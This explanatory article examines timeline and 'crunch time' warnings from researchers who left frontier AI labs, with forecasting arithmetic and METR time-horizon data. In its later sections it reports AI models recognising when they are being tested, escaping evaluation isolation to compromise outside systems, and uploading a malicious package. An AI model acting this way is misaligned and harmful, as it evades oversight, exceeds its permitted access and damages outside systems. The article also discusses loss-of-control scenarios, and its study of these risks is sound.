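# Short-timeline and "crunch time" claims by researchers who leave frontier AI labs

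## What departing researchers claim, and who has claimed it

Since 2023, a growing number of researchers have left the companies that build the most capable AI systems and warned the public, as they left or soon after, that the technology is dangerous. Some say that AI able to transform or endanger the world is only a few years away, or that the next year or two will determine how AI turns out. Others give no timeline and criticize a company's culture, its business plans or the general speed of the AI race.

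The best-known case is that of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who had worked at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and then for four months at Anthropic (the maker of Claude). He resigned in September 2026 with a post on X, in which he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, put the post's views at over 100 million within days, against 6.1 million for a 2024 resignation post that he calls nearly identical. He argues that more senior people had said the same thing, in one form or another, at least four times since 2023. He is right that they had raised the same general alarm, but their statements mostly did not match Coxon's on dates, which matter to anyone deciding how soon to act.

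### Terms

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, that trains the most capable general AI models. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Timelines are most useful when they give a probability by a date (say, 30% by 2030), because a year alone could mean the most likely year, the middle of a range or the earliest year worth planning for.

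Timeline claims also refer to different levels of AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but definitions differ. OpenAI defines it by economic output, as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Transformative AI is AI of any design whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Two people who both say "five years" can disagree a great deal if one means AGI and the other means superintelligence.

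Much of the argument for short timelines depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. An intelligence explosion is the very fast rise in capability that would follow if each round sped up the next. Crunch time is the short period before or during recursive self-improvement when, on this view, decisions settle the long-run outcome. Coxon reports that lab staff call the last stage of the race to self-improving AI the "endgame". Many of them fear that alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend, may not be ready by then. As a remedy, several of them favour pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development by agreement between labs or by law.

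Arguments about the dates often use a few technical terms. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group of former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses "automated coder" to mean an AI that can take over an AI company's coding work. A compute multiplier is the factor by which a better training method cuts the computing needed to reach the same model quality.

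### Four claims that often share a headline

A capability date is a claim about when AI will be able to do something. Joe Benton gave one two weeks after leaving Anthropic. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that "within the next couple of years" people may be living alongside AI agents that surpass every human now alive.

A self-improvement date is a claim about when AI systems will take over the research that produces their successors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who still works there, put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such dates depend heavily on how self-improvement is defined. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and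 developing its own successor", and concedes that "we are not there yet". Axios used the same term for AI that merely helps to speed up AI research, and Anthropic was already claiming early signs of that in May 2026, so self-improvement has begun under the looser definition. Clark's estimate concerns the stricter one, and even he, an optimist about the technology, left up to a 40% chance that it would take until after 2028.

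A decisive window is a period in which choices matter more than they will later. Coxon gave an example when he told WIRED magazine that colleagues have described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity", as Gonzales (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Someone can believe the window is near without expecting powerful AI soon, since they might think that the laws and company habits of 2027 will still govern a superintelligence built in 2040. Someone else could expect AGI by 2028 but see no special window before it, because they think people will have plenty of time to correct mistakes afterwards.

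A catastrophe probability, which lab staff call p(doom), is the chance of some disaster, usually human extinction or a permanent loss of control, by a given date. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and has not left, replied to Coxon's post by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cautions that inside a lab a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

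Hubinger is also a good example of someone who makes one of these claims without the others. In the posts that Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reproduces, he calls the risk from present models low and says that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. He names no year for either. A little arithmetic brings out how little his figure commits him to. Suppose that AI can cause extinction only by way of superintelligence. Then

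P(extinction by year T) = P(superintelligence by T) × P(extinction by T, given superintelligence by T).

A 10% answer is compatible with very different timelines. One person might think superintelligence is 90% likely within the decade and has about an 11% chance of killing everyone if it arrives. Another might think it is only 20% likely within the decade, a rather long timeline by the standards of this debate, but has a 50% chance of killing everyone if it arrives. If superintelligence is the only possible cause of those deaths, the 10% answer rules out only a chance of superintelligence below 10%. A timeline forecast doesn't constrain the risk estimate even that much. Clark's forecast could come true even if the successor model behaved perfectly and nobody died.

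Departing researchers sometimes report their colleagues' beliefs. Coxon's two most-quoted lines, on the end of the decade and on crunch time, both do this. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after working on the control of superhuman AI, said in an interview that many people there "think we could be 3 years away from something dangerous", a line quoted in NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* These statements are of some value as evidence of opinion inside a lab, since outsiders cannot easily poll the staff, but they are weak forecasts. They give no probabilities, "something dangerous" could mean almost anything, and a claim that something "could" happen stays true whatever the outcome, as long as the chance was above zero.

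### The departures since 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern neural-network research, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. He had thought general AI was decades away and was now shortening that estimate, though he gave no year. Fortune (2023) quoted his advice that developers should not scale their systems up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". Lichtenberg reports that Hinton put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20% in the same New York Times interview, while the commentator Andrew Doyle reports that he gave those odds later, and for extinction within thirty years. Doyle's version is more specific, but its thirty-year span is an odd fit for a claim about the end of the decade.

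Nearly all the exits of 2024 were from OpenAI. Kokotajlo left in April and refused to sign terms that would have stopped him from criticising the company. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner the same month. Both men later published forecasts centred on 2027, Aschenbrenner in *Situational Awareness* (2024) and Kokotajlo with colleagues in *AI 2027* (2025). Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led the company's Superalignment team, resigned in May. Miles Brundage and Rosie Campbell, who both worked on policy, followed in the autumn, and the safety researcher Steven Adler left at the end of the year. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, cites Kokotajlo's August 2024 estimate that nearly half of the staff who once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left.

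In one week of February 2026, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI, and two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left within 24 hours of each other. One of the co-founders was Jimmy Ba. CNN covered all of these departures.

The largest cluster came around Coxon's post, though some of the researchers in it had already left their labs. Benton had left Anthropic in late August, and wrote that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more. Josh Engels had left Google DeepMind three weeks before he posted about it on 12 September. Both were going to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Engels's colleague Bilal Chughtai announced his resignation two days after Engels's post, as the posts in DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) show. Robert O'Callahan, who worked on tools for chip design at Google, followed on 25 September.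 He had long planned the date around a backpacking trip and wrote on his blog that it had nothing to do with the viral resignations, according to Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'*. About the start of October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and explained himself in an Atlantic essay that Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes at length.

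| Person and lab | Exit | Claim | Date or probability stated | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google | Resigned, May 2023 | Capability date, without a year; later a catastrophe probability | General AI sooner than he had thought; later, 10–20% for extinction within thirty years | The New York Times, per Lichtenberg; later remarks, per Doyle |
| William Saunders, OpenAI | Resigned, 2024 | Capability date, as the view of colleagues | "3 years away from something dangerous" | Interview, per NDTV |
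| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Resigned, April 2024 | Capability date, published a year later | Around 2027 | *AI 2027* |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | OpenAI dismissed him, April 2024 | Capability date | AGI plausible by 2027 | *Situational Awareness* |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | Resigned, May 2024 | None of the four | None | Post on X, per Lichtenberg |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | Resigned, October 2024 | None of the four | None | His own newsletter |
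| Rosie Campbell, OpenAI | Resigned, late 2024 | Capability date and decisive window, both loose | "This decade"; the next few years | Farewell message and newsletter |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI | Resigned late 2024, announced January 2025 | None of the four | None | Post on X, per Nolan |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Resigned, February 2026 | None of the four | None | Open letter on X, per CNN |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Resigned, February 2026 | None of the four | None | Essay in The New York Times, per CNN |
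| Jimmy Ba, xAI | Announced his exit, February 2026 | Self-improvement date | Within 12 months | Post on X |
| Josh Engels, Google DeepMind | Left for METR, August 2026 | Catastrophe by a date, without a figure | Serious harm within five years | Post on X, per DNA India |
| Joe Benton, Anthropic | Left for METR, August 2026 | Capability date; catastrophe, without a figure | "The next couple of years"; "the next few years" | Benton |
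| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Resigned, September 2026 | Decisive window; catastrophe by a date, without a figure | The next year or two; "the end of the decade" | Post on X, per Financial Express; WIRED, per Gonzales |
| Bilal Chughtai, Google DeepMind | Resigned, September 2026 | None of the four | None | Posts on X and LinkedIn, per DNA India |
| Robert O'Callahan, Google | Resigned, September 2026 | None of the four | None | His blog, per Financial Express |
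| David Robinson, OpenAI | Resigned, about the start of October 2026 | None of the four | None | Essay in The Atlantic, per Mint |

The 10% estimate that journalists attach to the September exits is from Hubinger, who stayed. Of the people who left that season, Engels came closest to giving an estimate. Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* describes him as thinking the chance of serious harm is real but hard to quantify, and serious harm includes outcomes far less severe than extinction. Benton's warning of permanent disempowerment is conditional. He expects much worse than today's incidents if progress keeps its pace and the industry does not put more weight on safety.

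### Warnings that carry no date

Eight of the seventeen people in the table gave neither a date nor a probability. One of them is Leike, whose post Lichtenberg calls nearly identical to Coxon's. The line Lichtenberg quotes from it, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", is a complaint about one company's priorities and would be just as fair if AGI were thirty years away.

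Brundage is a harder case because he was writing directly about AGI. He had spent six years at OpenAI, most recently as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, and the company was disbanding the readiness team as he left. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that the world wasn't either, and added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. But he distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready at the relevant time, and he did not say in that passage when that time would be. His stated reasons for leaving were independence and the company's constraints on what he could publish. He also thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career. That suggests he did not expect the matter to be over by 2027, but the remark is weak evidence.

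Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, went further. Her farewell message asked colleagues to consider that their approach to safety might not suffice for the "vastly more powerful systems we think could arrive this decade", and said the next few years would be critical. This barely counts as giving a date, since "this decade" had about five years left and she did not say how likely she thought it was. She left because she could no longer see a place at OpenAI for her kind of work with Brundage and the readiness team gone, not because of the date.

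Adler's post expresses more dread than either. He said he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development", called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble", and said that no lab had a solution to alignment and that faster racing made it less likely that anyone would find one in time. He didn't say in time for what, and his remark about pace doesn't imply a date without an estimate of how far there is to go. When he thought about where to raise a family and how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would "even make it to that point". If that remark implies a timeline at all, it is one of decades.

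Sharma's and Hitzig's statements had even less to do with timelines. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril", which made headlines, but his letter was vague about Anthropic, and he gave no clear reason for leaving beyond how hard he had found it "to truly let our values govern our actions". Anthropic pointed out to CNN that he had led one research team and was not its head of safety. Hitzig objected to advertising. People had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, their relationships and their beliefs about God, believing it had no ulterior motive, and she feared that OpenAI's advertising plans could turn that archive into a means of manipulating them. If she is right, the harm needs no further progress in AI, so it is a mistake to count her as a believer in short timelines.

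The same mistake is easy to make with the latest departures. Milmo (2026), in *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning*, reported Robinson's resignation under a headline that also quotes another expert's "50% chance we all die", so a hurried reader could attribute that estimate to Robinson. In the passages Mint quotes, Robinson blames a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, and asks for new science before anyone creates systems significantly more capable than today's, but gives no timeline. O'Callahan calls the risk from superintelligence "real" and "uncertain", also without a timeline. Chughtai feared that humanity might be running out of time, but didn't say how much was left.

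A warning can be grave without giving a date. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to "permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. The warning has the same force whether that happens in 2028 or 2058. It doesn't help readers predict when superintelligence will arrive, but it is more useful than most of the dated statements in the table for deciding whether to worry.

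Ba, by contrast, made a checkable forecast when he left xAI, writing that recursive self-improvement loops would probably start within twelve months, or by February 2027. It is unclear whether he left because of this belief. CNN could not establish why the two co-founders left, and Musk said that a reorganisation meant to speed up growth had "required parting ways with some people". Checking the forecast will also require some agreement on what counts as a loop. If AI that speeds up AI research is enough, Anthropic was claiming early signs of it within three months of Ba's post. If the AI has to produce its successor unaided, Clark gave a little over even odds of that happening by a date nearly two years after Ba's.

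## The claim that the next year or two will decide the outcome

Between September and November 2026, Coxon explained himself in a thread on X, in interviews with six news organisations and on stage at Stanford University. He never set out the case for "crunch time" in full, but most of its steps appear in those remarks. Together they make a better argument than the line about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade, which is what most people heard.

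### From pretraining to resignation

Coxon worried about AI long before he worked on it. At school in Oxford he read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI that surpasses people. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* traces his fear of rogue AI partly to that book. He won a silver and a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where Benton was a teammate, and studied mathematics at Cambridge. He had what he calls the "wow" moment in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3 and showed that a language model becomes more capable when trained on more data. He traded commodities for a while, then joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for people who had not worked in AI.

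Jacob Coxon specialised in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code before other staff teach it how to behave. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* lists OpenAI's GPT-4o among his projects. His job showed him up close how quickly models were improving, but he saw less of the work to make them safe. A former colleague remembers him as a "normal researcher" with the usual concerns. A friend tried to talk him out of pretraining, arguing that it could be dangerous for the world, but he carried on.

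He seems to have carried on partly because he assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. He says the time when Kokotajlo and others were leaving OpenAI "felt like the warm-up to actual crunchtime". Then models improved at mathematics much faster than he had expected, and governments did not coordinate. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 hoping to find more emphasis on safety, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje*. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he left because of the pressure to win, combined with models that were becoming harder to monitor. He left before any of his Anthropic equity had vested.

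Supporters and critics both call him a whistleblower. He rejects the word because he gave away no company secrets and only said in public what AI researchers discuss in private. Nearly all of his argument therefore concerns matters that outsiders can look into.

### The dates he gave

Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, reprinted Coxon's full thread of 8 September, which contains one deadline, the end of the decade. He gave several more in interviews. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* collects what he told the Wall Street Journal and WIRED. The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, carried an interview he gave to the news agency AFP on 19 November outside Anthropic's headquarters, where protesters were calling for a ban on self-improving AI.

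| Where he said it | What he dated | When | Whose belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thread on X, 8 September, per Revkin | AI could kill everyone | By "the end of the decade" | "The people building AI" |
| Wall Street Journal, September, per International Business Times Australia | Things could already be out of control | End of 2027 | His own |
| WIRED, September, per International Business Times Australia | Crunch time | "The next year or two" | Colleagues at Anthropic |
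| WIRED, September, per International Business Times Australia | A catastrophic outcome, if alignment fails | "The next few years" | His own |
| CNN, September, per TVN24 | Recursive self-improvement, and with it a risk of extinction | Soon | His own |
| AFP, 19 November, per The Standard | Highly dangerous, highly advanced AI | End of 2027 | His own |

International Business Times Australia writes that Coxon "tightened the clock" in the interviews, but he had put a date on a different event. People could lose control of AI some years before it killed them, and the dates in the table make sense if he expects that order. Crunch time comes first, then a lab starts self-improvement in 2027, control may be lost by the end of that year, and everyone could be dead a few years later.

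The dates don't quite fit together. Two years from the thread is September 2028, but he posted it less than sixteen months before the end of 2027. If control could be gone by the end of 2027, two years is a generous estimate. "The end of the decade" could also mean the end of 2029 or the end of 2030, a difference that matters on such a short schedule.

Coxon's colleagues gave the extinction date less support than the coverage suggested. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans this decade. One of them, Hubinger, endorsed Coxon's post, but his own figure was for "the next decade", which most naturally means the ten years to 2036. Coxon also does not think that everyone who builds AI shares the fear. He wrote in the same thread that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the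 civilizational stakes". The "consensus" he described to WIRED is therefore a consensus at Anthropic, based on what one pretraining researcher heard there over four months.

Like the thread, the interviews gave no probabilities, and nearly every date came with a "could" or a "potentially". Other people gave similar dates that autumn. In November, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #194* that Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now had the intelligence explosion in 2027, and that Christiano saw a material risk of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Zvi himself saw a substantial risk of passing the point of no return in 2027. He also told readers to be prepared to reach 2029 with things looking mostly normal, an outcome that is also compatible with everything Coxon said about 2027.

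In September he told TIME that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", according to Gizmodo. In the Hindustan Times profile, about a week after he resigned, he accepted the label if it means someone who "thinks we're going to die if we don't change what we're doing". This is his least hedged remark, and it includes no timeframe. He said "going to die" rather than "could die", which suggests that he puts the danger well above Hubinger's 10% if the labs carry on as they are.

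### What he does not claim

Coxon said from the start that present AI cannot do what he fears, telling CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction". He thought current models could at worst hack into something and perhaps do a lot of damage to infrastructure, because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people on the scale that extinction would require. Gonzales notes that Coxon also remains enthusiastic about what AI could do for biology and medicine.

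He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic, his former employer, compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and told WIRED that it was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. This seems to conflict with the opening of his thread, where he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The two statements are consistent only if joining the race is itself irresponsible, however carefully a company then behaves, which does seem to be his view.

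Because of these concessions, critics can't rely on the easiest reply, that today's chatbots are harmless and Anthropic is careful. He already agrees with most of that. But he also has no misconduct at Anthropic to cite, so the case for a decisive year or two has to rest on an argument about systems that nobody has built yet.

### What "crunch time" and "endgame" mean

Crunch time usually means the stretch before a deadline when there is more work than time. The endgame in chess is the last phase, when few pieces are left and a mistake is hard to repair. Coxon told WIRED that both terms were "literal quotes" from his colleagues at Anthropic. In the Wall Street Journal passage that Revkin quotes, the terms come from many of Coxon's colleagues in the industry, who use them for the path towards self-improving models. The deadline, then, is the start of self-improvement, and the unfinished work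 is alignment. From his colleagues' perspective, Coxon said, this is when Anthropic and its competitors "decide the fate of humanity".

Coxon agrees with his colleagues about the timing but disagrees about what follows from it. Someone at Anthropic who believes that the decisive period has begun, and that other labs would handle it worse, has a reason to work harder and get there first. In his thread, Coxon put "endgame" in quotation marks and wrote of "entering" it as something a company chooses to do. He called that choice a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", referring to the workplace chat service. He also objected to trying to "speedrun" alignment, meaning to finish it as fast as possible. He wrote that anyone who attempts this should be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists.

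The belief can also be partly self-fulfilling. If the staff of each leading lab think that the decisive period has begun and that their rivals are reckless, each lab has a reason to hurry, and hurrying brings self-improvement closer. Coxon described something similar at Anthropic, telling Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" there about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead.

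### The argument, step by step

In its strongest form, the argument that Coxon's remarks add up to goes like this:

1. AI capabilities are rising quickly, and the rise is not slowing.
2. AI systems are taking over the research that produces better AI systems, and may soon do it without people.
3. Once they do, they could compress decades of research into months.
4. No lab has a plan for aligning the systems that would result.
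5. Competition keeps each lab from stopping alone.
6. So the choices that matter come before the process starts. If it could start in 2027, that leaves a year or two.

Coxon's premise about capabilities is mostly an observation, and he presented it as one that everybody shares. "We have all witnessed the progress," he wrote, in hacking, in transforming whole fields of work and in acquiring power and resources. His thread contains no measurements. Models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, but he gave no example of one acquiring "real power and resources". He was extrapolating when he wrote that the models "will soon be superhuman systems" and when he told AFP that the technology is heading towards systems that do "all aspects of human labor". His own experience partly supports the premise, since he had watched models go from struggling with arithmetic to doing mathematics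 that surprised a former Olympiad medallist.

Coxon's claim about AI research without people mixed an insider's report with an inference. He told AFP that Anthropic was planning to begin recursive self-improvement as early as 2027. An employee might well hear about such a plan, even one who stayed four months. But the plan is only evidence of what the company intends, and the company could find that the models aren't good enough to automate its research.

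Coxon must mean something close to the stricter sense of recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its successor unaided, because a company that is already doing the looser kind can't plan to begin it next year. He was more cautious on CNN than with AFP, calling self-improvement in the near future a very real possibility.

**Decades into months.** This is pure inference. Nobody has seen it happen, and Coxon said "potentially". The claim is precise enough to do some arithmetic with. Let D be the number of years that the research would take at the pace of 2026, and s the average factor by which AI speeds it up. Then

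finishing date = starting date + D / s.

If "decades" of progress means 20 years, the least it can mean, and self-improvement starts on the first day of 2027, research has to run 20 times faster on average to finish by the end of that year. If self-improvement starts in July, research has to run 40 times faster. A tenfold speed-up from January would finish the work at the end of 2028, and a fivefold one at the end of 2030. So if the decade ends in 2030, Coxon's end-of-decade claim sounds more dramatic but needs a much smaller speed-up than his claim about things being "out of control" by the end of 2027. AI may become dangerous well before it has made 20 years of progress, in which case all these factors would be smaller. But Coxon did not say how much progress is too much, so his date for losing control can't be derived from the compression claim.

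**No plan for alignment.** Coxon relies largely on other people for this step. The best evidence came from Hubinger, who wrote in his reply that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", but he was speaking for one company. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group that grades AI companies on their safety practices, offers a little outside support. Gonzales reports that its summer 2026 index gave Anthropic the best overall grade of any company, a C+, but gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety. Those grades describe policies and disclosures, so they are weak evidence of whether an alignment method would work.

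Coxon added his own observation that models now recognise when somebody is testing them, which he told Axios is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This matters because developers learn about a model mainly by testing it. If the model can tell a test from real use, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, and a lab could wrongly believe it had aligned the model.

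The break-ins of 2026 are more ambiguous. In July, OpenAI models got round the controls meant to isolate them during an internal evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Coxon told CNN that they had done it "entirely of their own accord". Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own. In the worst, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. According to Gonzales's summary of the company's later assessment, Claude had discounted or misread signs that it was on the real internet, and had carried on despite the possibility of harm. Stronger signs made little difference to Mythos 5, but it mostly stood down when researchers told it unambiguously that its actions were affecting the real internet. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model that stops when people tell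 it to is still under their control. But people have to notice in time to tell it, which would be much harder if research were moving twenty times faster.

In the thread, Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they think nobody else will act responsibly. He told CNN that people in the industry would like an international institution to require a reasonable pace, but fear that others will go faster and less safely if they hold back. He inferred from this that standards will slip. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Axios, just after saying that he had not seen anyone cut corners. Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, likewise introduces his TIME interview with the fear that the race is spinning out of control.

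The evidence is mixed on whether AI companies can slow down on their own. The National reports that more than 1,100 staff at leading AI companies signed a petition in July asking the US government to support a mechanism for pacing AI, which is what people would do if they thought their employers couldn't slow down alone. However, the day before Coxon's thread, OpenAI's top scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he expected developers to slow their work voluntarily. PBS reports that after the summer's break-ins, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. Stopping a few evaluations is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping the development of its next model, so these pauses only show that labs can hold back when the sacrifice is small.

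Coxon's explanation of the race also changed over the autumn. In September he described people who would gladly slow down if the others did. He was optimistic about coordination and thought the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American labs more viable. On 9 November, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he told the political scientist Rob Reich at Stanford that the labs, as financial entities, want to go as fast as possible, and that they pay "lip service" to slowing down to prevent a mass exodus of employees. Grayson (2026) reported on the same event in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*. Ten days later Coxon told AFP that only political action would slow the companies down.

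The remedy depends on which explanation is right. An agreement that each lab can trust the others to keep would be enough if the labs are trapped, but if they are chasing money, somebody has to force them to stop. Either explanation supports this step in the argument, but only as a prediction of what companies will do. Coxon also told AFP that Anthropic "should refuse" to pursue recursive self-improvement, which would be pointless to say if a company could not stop alone.

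The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the five steps before it. It also requires that people be unable to stop or redirect self-improvement once it has begun. Otherwise they could start it, see where it was going, and change their minds. Coxon came closest to defending this premise in the CNN interview, when he said that current models can't outsmart people on the scale that extinction would take. This implies that later models could, and that a system able to outsmart its developers would not let them correct it. At the end of his thread he asked lab researchers whether they wanted to begin training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". On this view, the decisive moment is the start of a training run, and whoever starts it may not know that they can't stop or redirect the process later.

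### Which steps carry the urgency

Doubts about the first two steps are mostly reasons to expect the crunch time later, not to reject the idea. If progress slows, or if AI can't do research unaided until 2036, then 2027 isn't decisive, but Coxon could make the rest of the argument again in 2035. The argument fails if AI never learns to do research without people, but that is a much bolder claim than saying the dates are too early. A delay would still be valuable, since ten more years might produce an alignment method or a treaty.

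Most of the urgency in Coxon's argument comes from the compression step, for which he offered the least evidence. If automated research ran only three times as fast as research does now, twenty years of progress would take nearly seven, and people would have time to study each generation of systems before it built the next. They could still lose control gradually, through many small decisions, but no single year would decide the outcome.

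If the alignment step is false, and some lab has a method that it has good reason to trust, self-improvement could begin in 2027 without being the kind of emergency he describes, provided every lab that reached the threshold used the method. It might well be another kind of emergency, since whoever controlled the resulting systems would have enormous power. The deadline also depends on competition. If the leading labs were able and willing to stop at the threshold and wait, there would be no fixed deadline, but one lab that carried on would bring it back.

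The claim depends just as much on an unstated premise, that nobody can reverse the process. If people could reliably shut down or retrain a self-improving system after a bad start, the choices made beforehand would still matter, but saying they "decide the fate of humanity" would be an exaggeration, even if Coxon were right about everything else.

A reader can doubt much of this argument and still be alarmed. It makes six claims, counting the five steps and the unstated premise, and the second is read here as a claim about 2027 or soon after. If the claims were independent, someone who gave each a 90% chance of being true should give all six together about 53%. At 70% each the figure is about 12%, and at 50% each it is less than 2%. The claims aren't independent, since alignment work would probably fall behind if research accelerated twentyfold, so the true figures for a given reader would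 be somewhat higher. Even so, people who find every claim more likely than not can differ by a factor of four or more on the conclusion.

Coxon's own plans also depend on the distinction between the date and the danger. At Stanford he said he was not sure that leaving had been right, because he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and he didn't rule out going back. Ten days later he told AFP that he would ideally do safety research but that "there's not enough time for that", and that AI was now "a political problem". People do safety research to try to make the alignment step false, and take political action to try to make the competition step false. If self-improvement starts in 2027, he is probably right that a law or an agreement could arrive sooner than a science of alignment, but if it starts in 2036, a mathematician who knows how these models are built may be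 more useful working in a lab than campaigning outside one.

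## Forecasts that derive a date from public trends

Coxon gave dates without showing how he reached them. Some people who left OpenAI before him have published their working, so readers can change an assumption and see how far the date moves. They take a quantity that has grown at a fairly steady rate, project it forward, and decide what level it must reach before AI can do a particular job. The growth rate usually has data behind it, but the required level is mostly a judgement, and disagreement about it can move the date by several years.

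### Counting orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness*, which he published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and counted better training methods in the same units as bigger computers. If a new method reaches the same model quality with a tenth of the computing, it is worth one order of magnitude, exactly as a training run ten times larger would be. Forecasters call the total effective compute:

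gain in effective compute = gain from more computing + gain from better algorithms

Aschenbrenner estimated that between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, computing contributed a gain of 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude and algorithms another 1 to 2, for a total of 4.5 to 6. For the four years after GPT-4, he expected a further 2 to 3 from computing and 1 to 3 from algorithms, with a best guess of about 5 in total, a factor of 100,000. A lab that took three months to train GPT-4 could then train an equivalent model in about a minute.

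He also expected progress from what he called "unhobbling", which means removing limits on how people can use a model's abilities. For example, a model does better on a hard math problem when it can work step by step than when it must answer immediately. Tools, longer memory and training on human feedback help in similar ways. Aschenbrenner didn't convert future gains of this kind into orders of magnitude, but he expected them to turn the chatbot into something more like a remote colleague, able to use a computer and work on a project for weeks.

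To get from these sums to AGI, he compared GPT-2's abilities to a preschooler's and GPT-4's to a smart high-school student's. He argued that another jump of that size should produce a model that could do the work of an AI researcher. He concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and he expected automated researchers to set off an intelligence explosion soon afterwards.

Aschenbrenner's estimates for computing and algorithms were reasonable extensions of past growth. His comparison of models with schoolchildren is much weaker, because school years aren't evenly spaced units of ability. Five more orders of magnitude of progress in computing and algorithms might produce a model that can do a researcher's work, or only one comparable to a student who has read everything. He admitted that labs might run short of text to train on, and that companies could not keep multiplying their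 spending far into the 2030s. He therefore thought that AGI would probably either arrive within the decade or take much longer.

### METR's time horizon

METR, the organisation that Benton and Engels joined, offered a better scale in March 2025. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have AI agents attempt the same tasks. The agents fail more often as the tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form it is

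P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls, and H is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals H, the formula gives one half. The same curve also gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

The hours measure how long a task takes a person, and the model might need only a fraction of that time. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean the model can stand in for an employee for a day and a half. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) repeats MIT Technology Review's remark that people often misinterpreted the original plot.

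In METR's series, the 50% horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. GPT-5 reached about three and a half hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it gave only a lower bound of 16 hours.

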